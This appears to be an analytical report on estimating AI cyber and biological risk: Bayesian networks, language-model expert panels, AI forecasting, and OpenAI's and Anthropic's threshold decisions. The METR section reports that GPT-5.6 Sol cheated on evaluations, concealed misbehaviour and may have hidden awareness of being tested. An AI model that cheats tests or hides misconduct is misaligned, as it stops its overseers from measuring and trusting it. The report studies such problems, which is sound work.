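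### Defenders and safeguards

The nine models describe in detail how attackers might use AI, but keep defences fixed. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be right for the first months after a new model appears, but it is less convincing for an annual estimate, since companies can use the same systems to find and repair their weaknesses. In the earlier case where AI multiplied harm by 3.4, defenders who halved the attackers' success rate would cut that multiplier to 1.7.

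The models, like the workshop, also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, with no safeguards in the way. Group A's average of 58% on the fourth task therefore applies to criminals who can use the AI system freely. If only a third of groups got past the safeguards, the overall success rate would be 36%. The researchers leave this factor out because determined attackers can still get around most safeguards, but they say it will need to be included as safeguards improve.

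Both assumptions raise the estimates. Other factors lower them. For example, the estimates don't include any link between success and the number of attackers, they leave out entirely new kinds of attack, and rare but enormous losses are hard to judge by intuition. Nobody can say which effect is larger, so the totals can't serve as an upper or lower bound.

### Berkeley's proposal for Bayesian networks

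Jackson, Raman and their co-authors, writing for the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, propose using Bayesian networks more. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow represents an influence, and each variable has a set of probabilities. When someone learns the value of one variable, the rules of probability determine how much the probabilities of the others should change.

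SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but very simple ones. They can calculate the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but not, for instance, how much success at one step should raise the estimated chance of success at another. Jackson and colleagues want networks that combine benchmarks, attacks staged by testers, incident reports and expert opinion, and that analysts keep updating as evidence arrives. Each expert's opinion would count as a number of observations based on the expert's confidence, so real data could gradually outweigh it.

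Such a network could include the inference gap as a variable. For the fourth Cybench task, suppose an analyst thinks Group A and Group B are equally likely to be right. The chance that the criminals succeed is then about 46%, halfway between 58% and 33%. Suppose a trial then tests whether a model with this score helps people through a messy, realistic but harmless exercise. The analyst expects a positive result with 80% probability if Group A is right and 20% if Group B is right.

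| Trial result | Probability that Group A is right | Criminals' chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 50% | 46% |
| Positive | 80% | 53% |
| Negative | 20% | 38% |

The same result would also change every other estimate in the network that depends on what Cybench measures. An averaged panel forecast of 46% can't be updated in this way, because averaging discards the two explanations behind it. The example also shows how far the trial's result could move the estimate, which gives a measure of the trial's value before anyone runs it.

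Jackson and colleagues overstate the contrast between Bayesian networks and other methods when they write that Monte Carlo simulation typically requires established historical data. SaferAI ran Monte Carlo simulations in a Bayesian network using largely expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues are right that a network can represent a catastrophe that has never happened, and they point to successful uses in ecology, shipping and the chemical industry, where data are also scarce. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and in AI there are few past cases to check them against.

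The Berkeley researchers list several of these difficulties. Industry reports may exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it, and experts disagree about how serious the theoretical threats are. A network's structure and numbers both soon go out of date if nobody maintains them. The researchers also say that statistical methods can't determine how much risk is intolerable, since that is a question for society.

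### Testing the models against events

Other industries have used calculations like these for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the chances of the smaller failures that lead to it. SaferAI cites nuclear power and aviation as models for AI. Jackson and colleagues, in their account of the workshop on open problems, explain that the comparison is limited because nuclear engineers can largely list in advance how a reactor might fail. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, so a list of their failures is never complete, and attackers will look for whatever it has missed.

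In the paper, researchers from SaferAI and Berkeley compare their two approaches with the help of 22 experts. They sort the open questions under five headings: the structure of risk models, their scope and level of detail, the use of evidence, validation, and governance. They leave all of these questions open, but try to clarify them and to separate problems caused by missing data from those caused by conceptual disagreement or poor coordination. More incident reports, for example, would help estimate the number of attackers but wouldn't settle the disagreement between Group A and Group B.

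Cyber models are easier to validate than models of bioterrorism. Ransomware attacks happen constantly, so people can notice when a forecast of next year's number is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage, which would need correcting if consistent records showed no change. One of their own models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks of a certain kind once AI systems saturate BountyBench. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see.

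Such a change would be harder to explain than to detect, because AI systems, criminal tactics and defences all develop at the same time. Attacks might rise for reasons unrelated to AI, or stay level because companies responded in time. The researchers think uplift trials are probably the cleanest test, and they hope to register predictions before the results are known. Each prediction would have to cover a single factor, such as how much a model raises the success rate of one step, because no trial can reproduce the number of criminals in the world or their willingness to attack.

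## Language models in place of human experts

SaferAI had human estimates for only one of its nine cyber scenarios because expert panels are slow and expensive. Its models need thousands of estimates, and the ransomware panel alone took weeks or months. Lorenz and Fritz note in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Developers may release new models in that time. An American study of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and several years. Some researchers have therefore tried replacing the experts with a language model that plays several specialists.

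### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz run a two-round Delphi study with a language model in every role. They write five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer, and give each one to a separate copy of the model. Each copy also receives the evidence that a human expert would see. Another copy acts as mediator and summarises the first answers without recommending a value. The personas then revise their estimates, and the researchers average the results.

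Repeating SaferAI's ransomware panel with language models took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, researchers can remove one piece of evidence and run the panel again to see how much the estimate depended on it. They can also start each question with a fresh copy of the model that has no earlier answer to anchor on, which is impossible with people.

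### Predicting a missing benchmark score

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They took AI agents' published results on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym (a test based on 1,507 software vulnerabilities). They removed one result at a time and asked a panel to predict it from the others. In the revised version of the paper, correlations between predicted and actual scores range from 0.91 to 0.98. On Cybench, the average error was under 5 percentage points for both models.

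Simple rules also do fairly well on some of these tests. On BountyBench, predicting each score from the other agents' average on the same type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. On the other two benchmarks, the same rule gives a correlation of exactly −1, because the higher the score left out, the lower the average of the rest. Correlations therefore make the rule look worse than it is, and Brier scores are a fairer comparison. Across all three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.129, while predicting the overall average success rate for every agent would have scored 0.163. GPT-5.1's score is 21% lower, which is a useful improvement but less impressive than a correlation of 0.98 suggests.

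The panels also relied heavily on knowing which AI systems they were assessing. In the paper's first version, hiding the names and descriptions reduced the correlation on Cybench from above 0.85 to around zero or below. On BountyBench, where the remaining numbers are more informative, it fell only from above 0.92 to about 0.82. The models had not simply memorised the Cybench scores, since their average errors were 13 to 19 points when Lorenz and Fritz asked for those scores without showing any other results. But a model given the name "Claude 3 Opus" can draw on everything it has learned about that system, whereas it has no comparable information about an unnamed criminal group.

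The panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The first version of the paper required for reliability that such ranges contain the true score about as often as claimed, and described failure as disqualifying. A hit rate of 39% would fail that condition at any confidence level analysts normally use.

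### Agreement with human panels

Estimates of an attacker's chance of success cannot be checked against a known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated panels with three human ones: SaferAI's Cybench workshop, its ransomware panel, and a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The simulated and human panels agreed fairly well on most quantities. The ice-sheet comparison is the weakest of the three because GPT-5.1's training data run to September 2024 and may include the human panel's published answers.

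On the workshop questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. Lorenz and Fritz emphasise that the simulated panel was closer to one human group than the human groups were to each other, but the same figures imply that it was at least 11.6 points from Group B. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher still and differed from Group A's by an average of 12.8 points. The human groups had disagreed about whether competition tasks resemble real attacks, and agreement between a simulated panel and Group A does not show that Group A was right.

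The simulated ransomware panels disagreed most about quantities. The table gives each panel's median final estimates for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last row is the product of the first two rows and gives only a rough idea of the total.

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
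| Total attempts each year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

GPT-5.1's estimates imply about four times as many attempts as without AI, the human experts' estimates six times, and Claude Opus 4.1's nearly eighty times. The models' written reasons do not explain the gap between the two models, because both include the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

Murray and colleagues found an error in the other direction when they compared their own simulated experts with the same human panel. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas and a single round, because a second round had made little difference in early tests. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the humans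 did, and their uncertainty did not grow steadily with the AI system's abilities, whereas the humans' uncertainty did. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve harder tasks.

One Anthropic model gave much lower quantities than the human experts, and another gave much higher ones. The prompts and the number of rounds also differed, so the models may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, an organiser could not correct a simulated panel by multiplying its answers by a fixed number. Fritz co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent.

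A simulated panel can agree perfectly with a human panel and still be inaccurate. One that exactly matched the virologists' forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial would have been just as wrong as they were. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so they may well repeat mistakes that are common among experts.

### Model forecasters on questions that resolve

Better evidence of accuracy comes from ordinary forecasting questions. The main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, it is designed to take half its questions from prediction markets and generate the rest automatically from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts.

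The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the statistics behind the institute's claim of parity in July 2026. The p-value for the system from the company Cassi AI is 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the institute says that more results could change its conclusion.

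Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. These criticisms are fair, because superforecasters normally work in teams, and teams do better. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the results.

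Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also notes that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating it, the chance that at least one would is 64%.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer contest, though Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI win at 15% while it was under way, as Hindustan Times reports in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

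Luck has a large effect on placings based on fifty questions. Partway through the summer, the Preseen system that had come third in spring was in about 40th place. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes the placings as "more like exhibition results" than strict tests. Even so, the placings and the ForecastBench results together make it hard to argue that the best AI systems are far behind the best human forecasters on short-term questions about public events.

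Risk models need estimates of quantities that have no market price, such as an attacker's chance of success. Many ForecastBench questions, by contrast, come with a market price, and Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Risk models also rely on conditional questions, such as how many groups would attack if an AI system could solve a certain task. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions, though a new test was still in progress.

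### Five personas, one model

Personas that come from one model share its training data and its habits, so their errors may be nearly the same, and averaging would then cancel out very little. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters.

| Correlation between errors | 5 personas are worth | 1,000 personas are worth |
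|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding personas takes little effort, but if their errors are highly correlated, it adds almost no information and makes the panel's estimate look more precise than it is. For questions about attackers, nobody can measure that correlation without knowing the answers. One of Lorenz and Fritz's experiments suggests that the personas matter little. When they replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, the panel's workshop estimates moved by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. Switching from one model to the other moved them by at least 7.8 points.

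A badly worded question in the ransomware study shows how most of a simulated panel can make the same error. The experts had to estimate the average ransom, and their information sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted estimates that started from $550,000, as the human experts' did. But the question could also mean the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing, which is about $165,000. Four of the five personas in each simulated panel started from this lower figure.

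The second round made this worse for Claude Opus 4.1. The mediator's summary showed that one persona's estimate was far above the rest, and that persona cut it from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier, even though it was the only one using the intended reading. Once Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every persona's initial estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

Such deference seems to be common in simulated panels. About half of their written reasons mentioned the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human experts' reasons. The first round had no feedback to mention, so nearly all the second-round reasons must have mentioned it. The human experts had discussed their estimates in a live meeting and may have felt no need to write about it, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

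The written reasons are also a poor way to find such errors. The $165,000 appeared only in the longer reasoning that Claude Opus 4.1 produced before answering, not in its answers. Lorenz and Fritz classified 1,862 explanations from people and models by the type of argument they used. Once the panel and the question were known, the type of argument explained only another 1.8% of the variation in uplift estimates. A reviewer could therefore find every written reason sensible and still have little idea why one panel's estimate was six times another's.

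Using models from several developers should reduce the shared errors, but some would remain because the developers train on much of the same public text. It would at least reveal disagreements like the one over the number of criminal groups. An organiser should report each model's answer separately, since averaging 27 and 175 would hide the disagreement, which is the most useful information.

### Models that assess systems like themselves

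When a simulated panel forecasts AI risk, the language model may be assessing itself, which would not happen if the subject were ice sheets. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much AI would help attackers, and its own Cybench score of 55% helped define what current AI could do, so it was partly estimating the danger of its own abilities. Its developer would benefit from a low estimate, and a developer's training can affect how a model describes AI risks, even unintentionally.

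Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of total risk were lower than the human experts', but this is weak evidence of a bias in favour of its own developer's systems, because Claude Opus 4.1, from the same developer, estimated far more attackers than the humans did. A direct test would be to ask models from several developers the same question, changing only which company's system the attackers are said to use. If models consistently gave lower estimates for their own developer's systems, nobody should use them to assess those systems.

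A model can also make unintentional errors because it has little information about AI systems released after its training data end. Its estimate may assume that an attacker has much weaker tools than those now available. Researchers can correct this by including recent results in the evidence they give the model, but the estimate then depends on which results they choose.

The ransom question suggests that, for now, a safer use for simulated panels is checking the wording of questions. In their reasoning, all five of GPT-5.1's personas mentioned the inconsistency in the question. An organiser who ran such a panel first could have corrected the wording for a few dollars, before nine specialists spent weeks on the questions. To find out whether simulated panels can do more than this, researchers could ask them and human experts to predict the results of uplift trials before publication. A model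 can answer hundreds of such questions, so the main limit would be the shortage of completed trials.

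## How developers and governments weigh the two kinds of evidence

Developers can't wait for better trials or panels before every launch, so they have to decide with the test scores and expert opinions they have. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents from 2026 show that high scores were often enough to make a company take precautions. To decide whether a model had reached a more serious threshold, the companies relied much more on people who had worked with the model.

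### OpenAI's cyber levels

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach the High level for cybersecurity, but predicted that models would cross it "in the near future". Soon afterwards, OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released on 5 February 2026, was the first model it treated that way.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities. OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills. It chose a test for each skill and set a passing mark.

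| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using vulnerabilities | Professional hacking competition tasks | about the same | about the same |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Running a whole operation | Cyber Range, simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI says a model must pass all three tests to qualify as High, but that passing them is not enough, partly because the simulated networks lack the defences and clutter of real ones. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could not use a low score to rule out High, as it usually did.

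The margin may have been tiny. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High threshold because it was not consistent enough. CVE-Bench is OpenAI's test of consistency, so the rise from 87% to 90% may have made the difference. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the rise amounts to about three extra successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. On Cyber Range, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time. Allowing repeated attempts is sensible, since an attacker can also keep trying, but it makes false alarms more likely.

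The results of outside testing were less alarming. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, in any of three categories of hacking task, although Irregular may have used different agent software for the two models. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed all of Irregular's realistic multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as "a conservative deployment posture". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits" High, while the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (both quoted in Fortune, 2026). Someone who read Altman's post would reasonably have thought the model much more likely to have High capability than someone who read the system card.

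Six months later, OpenAI faced a similar decision about Critical, the level above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says that several days of tests and expert assessments of a coming model, Astra, had left the company unable to rule out Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary".

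OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and built working attacks on both.

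The attacks are better evidence than the scores because they are examples of the ability itself, so much less has to be inferred. Some judgement was still necessary because the definition requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI describes expert-led attacks on only two, plus two unknown flaws that Astra used during the benchmark.

A single successful demonstration of this kind proves that a model can do something, but a failure may mean only that the testers did not know how to get the best out of the model. Expert testing is therefore weaker evidence when a company uses it to say that a model has not reached a threshold, as Anthropic did on the same day.

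### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

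Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, compared with 0.22 for the average expert. It did badly on another test, but Anthropic doubts that test's validity and plans to drop it. The exact scores hardly mattered, because Anthropic already treated weaker models as having reached CB-1 and had the safeguards in place.

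Mythos 5.1 exceeded the mark for notable ability on both automated tests for CB-2. In one, a task in modelling and designing biological sequences, it outperformed at least three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, because specialists who worked with it found serious weaknesses. It rarely had new ideas, accepted poor plans until someone challenged them, sometimes misreported earlier research findings, and presented guesses as reliable figures.

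The specialists rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4, which supports the decision, since CB-2 is about replacing world-leading experts. But the chemists' disagreement suggests that the rating depends heavily on who uses the model or what they ask it to do.

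Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the decision. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, ordinary specialists are not the "small number of world-leading specialists" in the CB-2 definition. The exercise also could not measure uplift, because every team had the model.

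The specialists' ratings may also have been too low. Most of the specialists used an earlier version without safety training, which Anthropic suspects had more serious weaknesses than the final model. The company also says that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the best scientific help from a model. An attacker with months to practise might do better than the specialists did.

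Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biological safeguards as the previous Mythos model, although it judged that neither had reached the CB-2 threshold. This is a sensible way to treat a near miss, because precautions can increase with the probability that a model has reached the threshold, even if the threshold is yes-or-no.

### Judging AI research after the tests ran out

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. Anthropic used to run a set of research tasks to help decide whether a model met this threshold. It did not run them for Mythos 5.1 because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them.

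Anthropic now relied mainly on everyday experience. Its staff had used the model extensively before release, and the company concluded that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. It supported this conclusion with examples of mistakes that a skilled researcher would not have made. It also said it was less confident than in earlier risk reports, because its most concrete tests had saturated and there were early signs of acceleration.

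Staff surveys are a more systematic way to collect the same kind of evidence. In a survey for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card from November 2025, Anthropic asked heavy users how much the model increased their productivity. The median answer was that it doubled their output, and the average was more than threefold. These numbers are probably too high. In METR's first programming trial, developers thought AI had saved them time when it had actually slowed them down. METR's *Featured Research* describes a later survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the effect was so large. When Anthropic staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, some claimed that it had produced large research gains, but Anthropic found that these claims did not hold up.

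Even an accurate survey would not show how much faster research is moving. Suppose a project's time is split equally between writing code and waiting for experiments to run. A model that doubles coding speed would shorten the project by a quarter, making it only 1.33 times as fast. Anthropic therefore looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI, and says it has not seen one.

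Most of the judgement lies in deciding what caused a change in the data. METR later found that the growth of Anthropic's capability scores had nearly doubled. Automated research could have caused this, but so could better chips, more staff or a new training method. The internal measurements that could distinguish between these explanations are mostly confidential, and Anthropic removed many of them from the public version of its August risk report.

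Developers can still use scores to decide the easier cases. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the research threshold because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This saves a lot of work, but if the company was wrong about Mythos 5, comparing weaker models with it could lead to the same error about them.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had been right to release Claude Opus 4.6 but that its way of reaching such decisions was breaking down. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he predicted that this process would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. A company whose models are still far from the threshold can make several right decisions in a row with a poor procedure, and its staff may then trust that procedure even though it has never been tested on a close case.

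### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating prevented METR from measuring a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

This has some justification, because a poor measurement can be good enough if a model is far from the threshold. Judging by other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, Sol was not far ahead of its competitors, so if they could not automate research, it probably couldn't either. However, the argument assumes that capabilities do not jump suddenly, so it would fail if they did, which is the case that worries people most. It also relied on scores that METR received from the company whose model it was judging.

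METR had access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. It focused on capability because it thought that lack of ability was still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. METR also noticed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this, arguing that if OpenAI could catch these problems, it would probably catch worse ones.

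METR warned that a future model with fewer visible problems could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide them. Apollo Research, another outside group, found that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says this might complicate METR's reassurance. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without mentioning it. These explanations would have opposite implications for how far to trust its test results.

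### Insiders and outside evaluators

A developer's staff know its models better than anyone else. They may use a model for weeks before its release, and they see failures that the company never publishes. But their employer loses money when a launch is late, which can bias their judgement even if they are honest. Someone who wants a model to be safe enough may stop looking for problems too early.

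The bias can also work against release. An engineer who is excited about a new model may exaggerate how much it helps, making it seem closer to the research threshold than it is. Outsiders can't assume that the two biases cancel out, because engineers fill in the survey while managers interpret the results. It would help if companies published all the survey answers and the opinions of staff who disagreed with the final decision.

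Outside evaluators have less to gain from a launch than developers do, but they depend on developers for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which were partnerships with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. An evaluator might worry that publishing harsh conclusions would lead to losing that access.

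METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it also says OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions based on confidential information, so the public should not regard the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Evaluators rarely state the limits of their independence so clearly, and METR deserves credit for doing so.

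Outsiders can sometimes examine a company's reasoning as well as its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For this review, Anthropic shared its internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI research is speeding up. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of documents they cannot see, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to want a favourable conclusion. Anthropic also reports that METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 gave results consistent with Anthropic's own judgement.

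By November 2026, METR had proposed a more regular arrangement in which developers would work with it to publish evidence on how much automation is speeding up their research, what their internal incidents show, and whether their AI agents could cause serious harm without anyone noticing. The proposal covers much of the evidence that system cards leave out, but METR cannot make companies accept it.

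### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond requests for voluntary access and places legal duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers who don't sign still have to comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers the code.

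The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks companies to model how their systems could lead to severe harm and to use those models when designing their tests. They must then estimate the likelihood and severity of each major risk. An estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate", so a company could comply without giving a number that anyone could later score.

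Companies must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on joint forecasts with other developers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the Code discussed combining their estimates into an industry view. The companies should also publish their separate forecasts so that outsiders can score them.

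The Code also requires outside evaluation. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip it if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Benchmark results are part of that comparison. The second exemption is reasonable for a clearly weaker model, as with Sonnet 5, but it allows companies to use test scores to avoid outside experts who might notice what the tests missed.

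### Which mistake to risk

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public unprotected. The report also warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how models behave in use, so it gives little support to treating a low score as proof of safety.

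The same dilemma applies to every launch. A false alarm delays a product and puts unnecessary restrictions on its users, while a miss exposes the public to harm. Let p be the probability that a model has reached a threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Adding safeguards is worthwhile if

p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as costly, it is about 5%.

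In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has reached a threshold. The model then gets a low score, which is three times as likely if it has not reached the threshold as if it has. This lowers the chance to 7.7%. A respected specialist tries the model and is still worried. The table shows how the decision depends on whether that worry is twice or four times as likely if the model has reached the threshold as if it has not.

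| Evidence | Probability | Add safeguards if a miss is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Low score only | 7.7% | 12 times as costly |
| Low score and a worried specialist (twice as likely) | 14.3% | 6 times as costly |
| Low score and a more reliable specialist (four times as likely) | 25% | 3 times as costly |

A company should add safeguards in all three cases if it considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and in none of them if it considers the two mistakes equally bad. The specialist's greater accuracy would not change either decision. The specialist's opinion matters only to companies between these extremes, so disagreements about whether to listen to a worried expert are often about how bad each mistake would be.

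This helps explain why the companies seem to apply different standards of proof. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, and Anthropic did the same for CB-1. But Anthropic concluded that its model had not reached the thresholds for CB-2 and automated research, despite high scores on the first and saturated tests for the second. The evidence was different in each case, and Anthropic may simply have been right. However, a company may also be more willing to apply a label it isn't sure about when it already has the safeguards, because the precautions are then easier to take.

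A developer that delays a launch loses revenue, while most of the damage from a biological or cyber attack would fall on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set its cutoff for delaying a launch too high. This is one of the best arguments for regulation, and it applies even if the company's forecasts are perfectly accurate.

False alarms can harm the public too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards could also disrupt defensive security work, and a defender who loses access for a week may leave a vulnerability open. Anthropic also expects the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, to block some harmless requests.

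Companies can often correct a false alarm later. OpenAI describes its approach with GPT-5.6 as starting conservatively and adjusting as it learns from real use. A missed danger is harder to reverse, especially if the company has let people download the model. This favours caution at launch, but only if the company then checks whether its restrictions were necessary, because attacks will reveal the dangers it missed but not its false alarms.

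Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a probability cutoff in these documents. If a company committed to adding safeguards whenever it saw at least a 5% chance that a model had reached a threshold, outsiders could tell whether they disagreed with its forecast or with how much risk it was willing to take.
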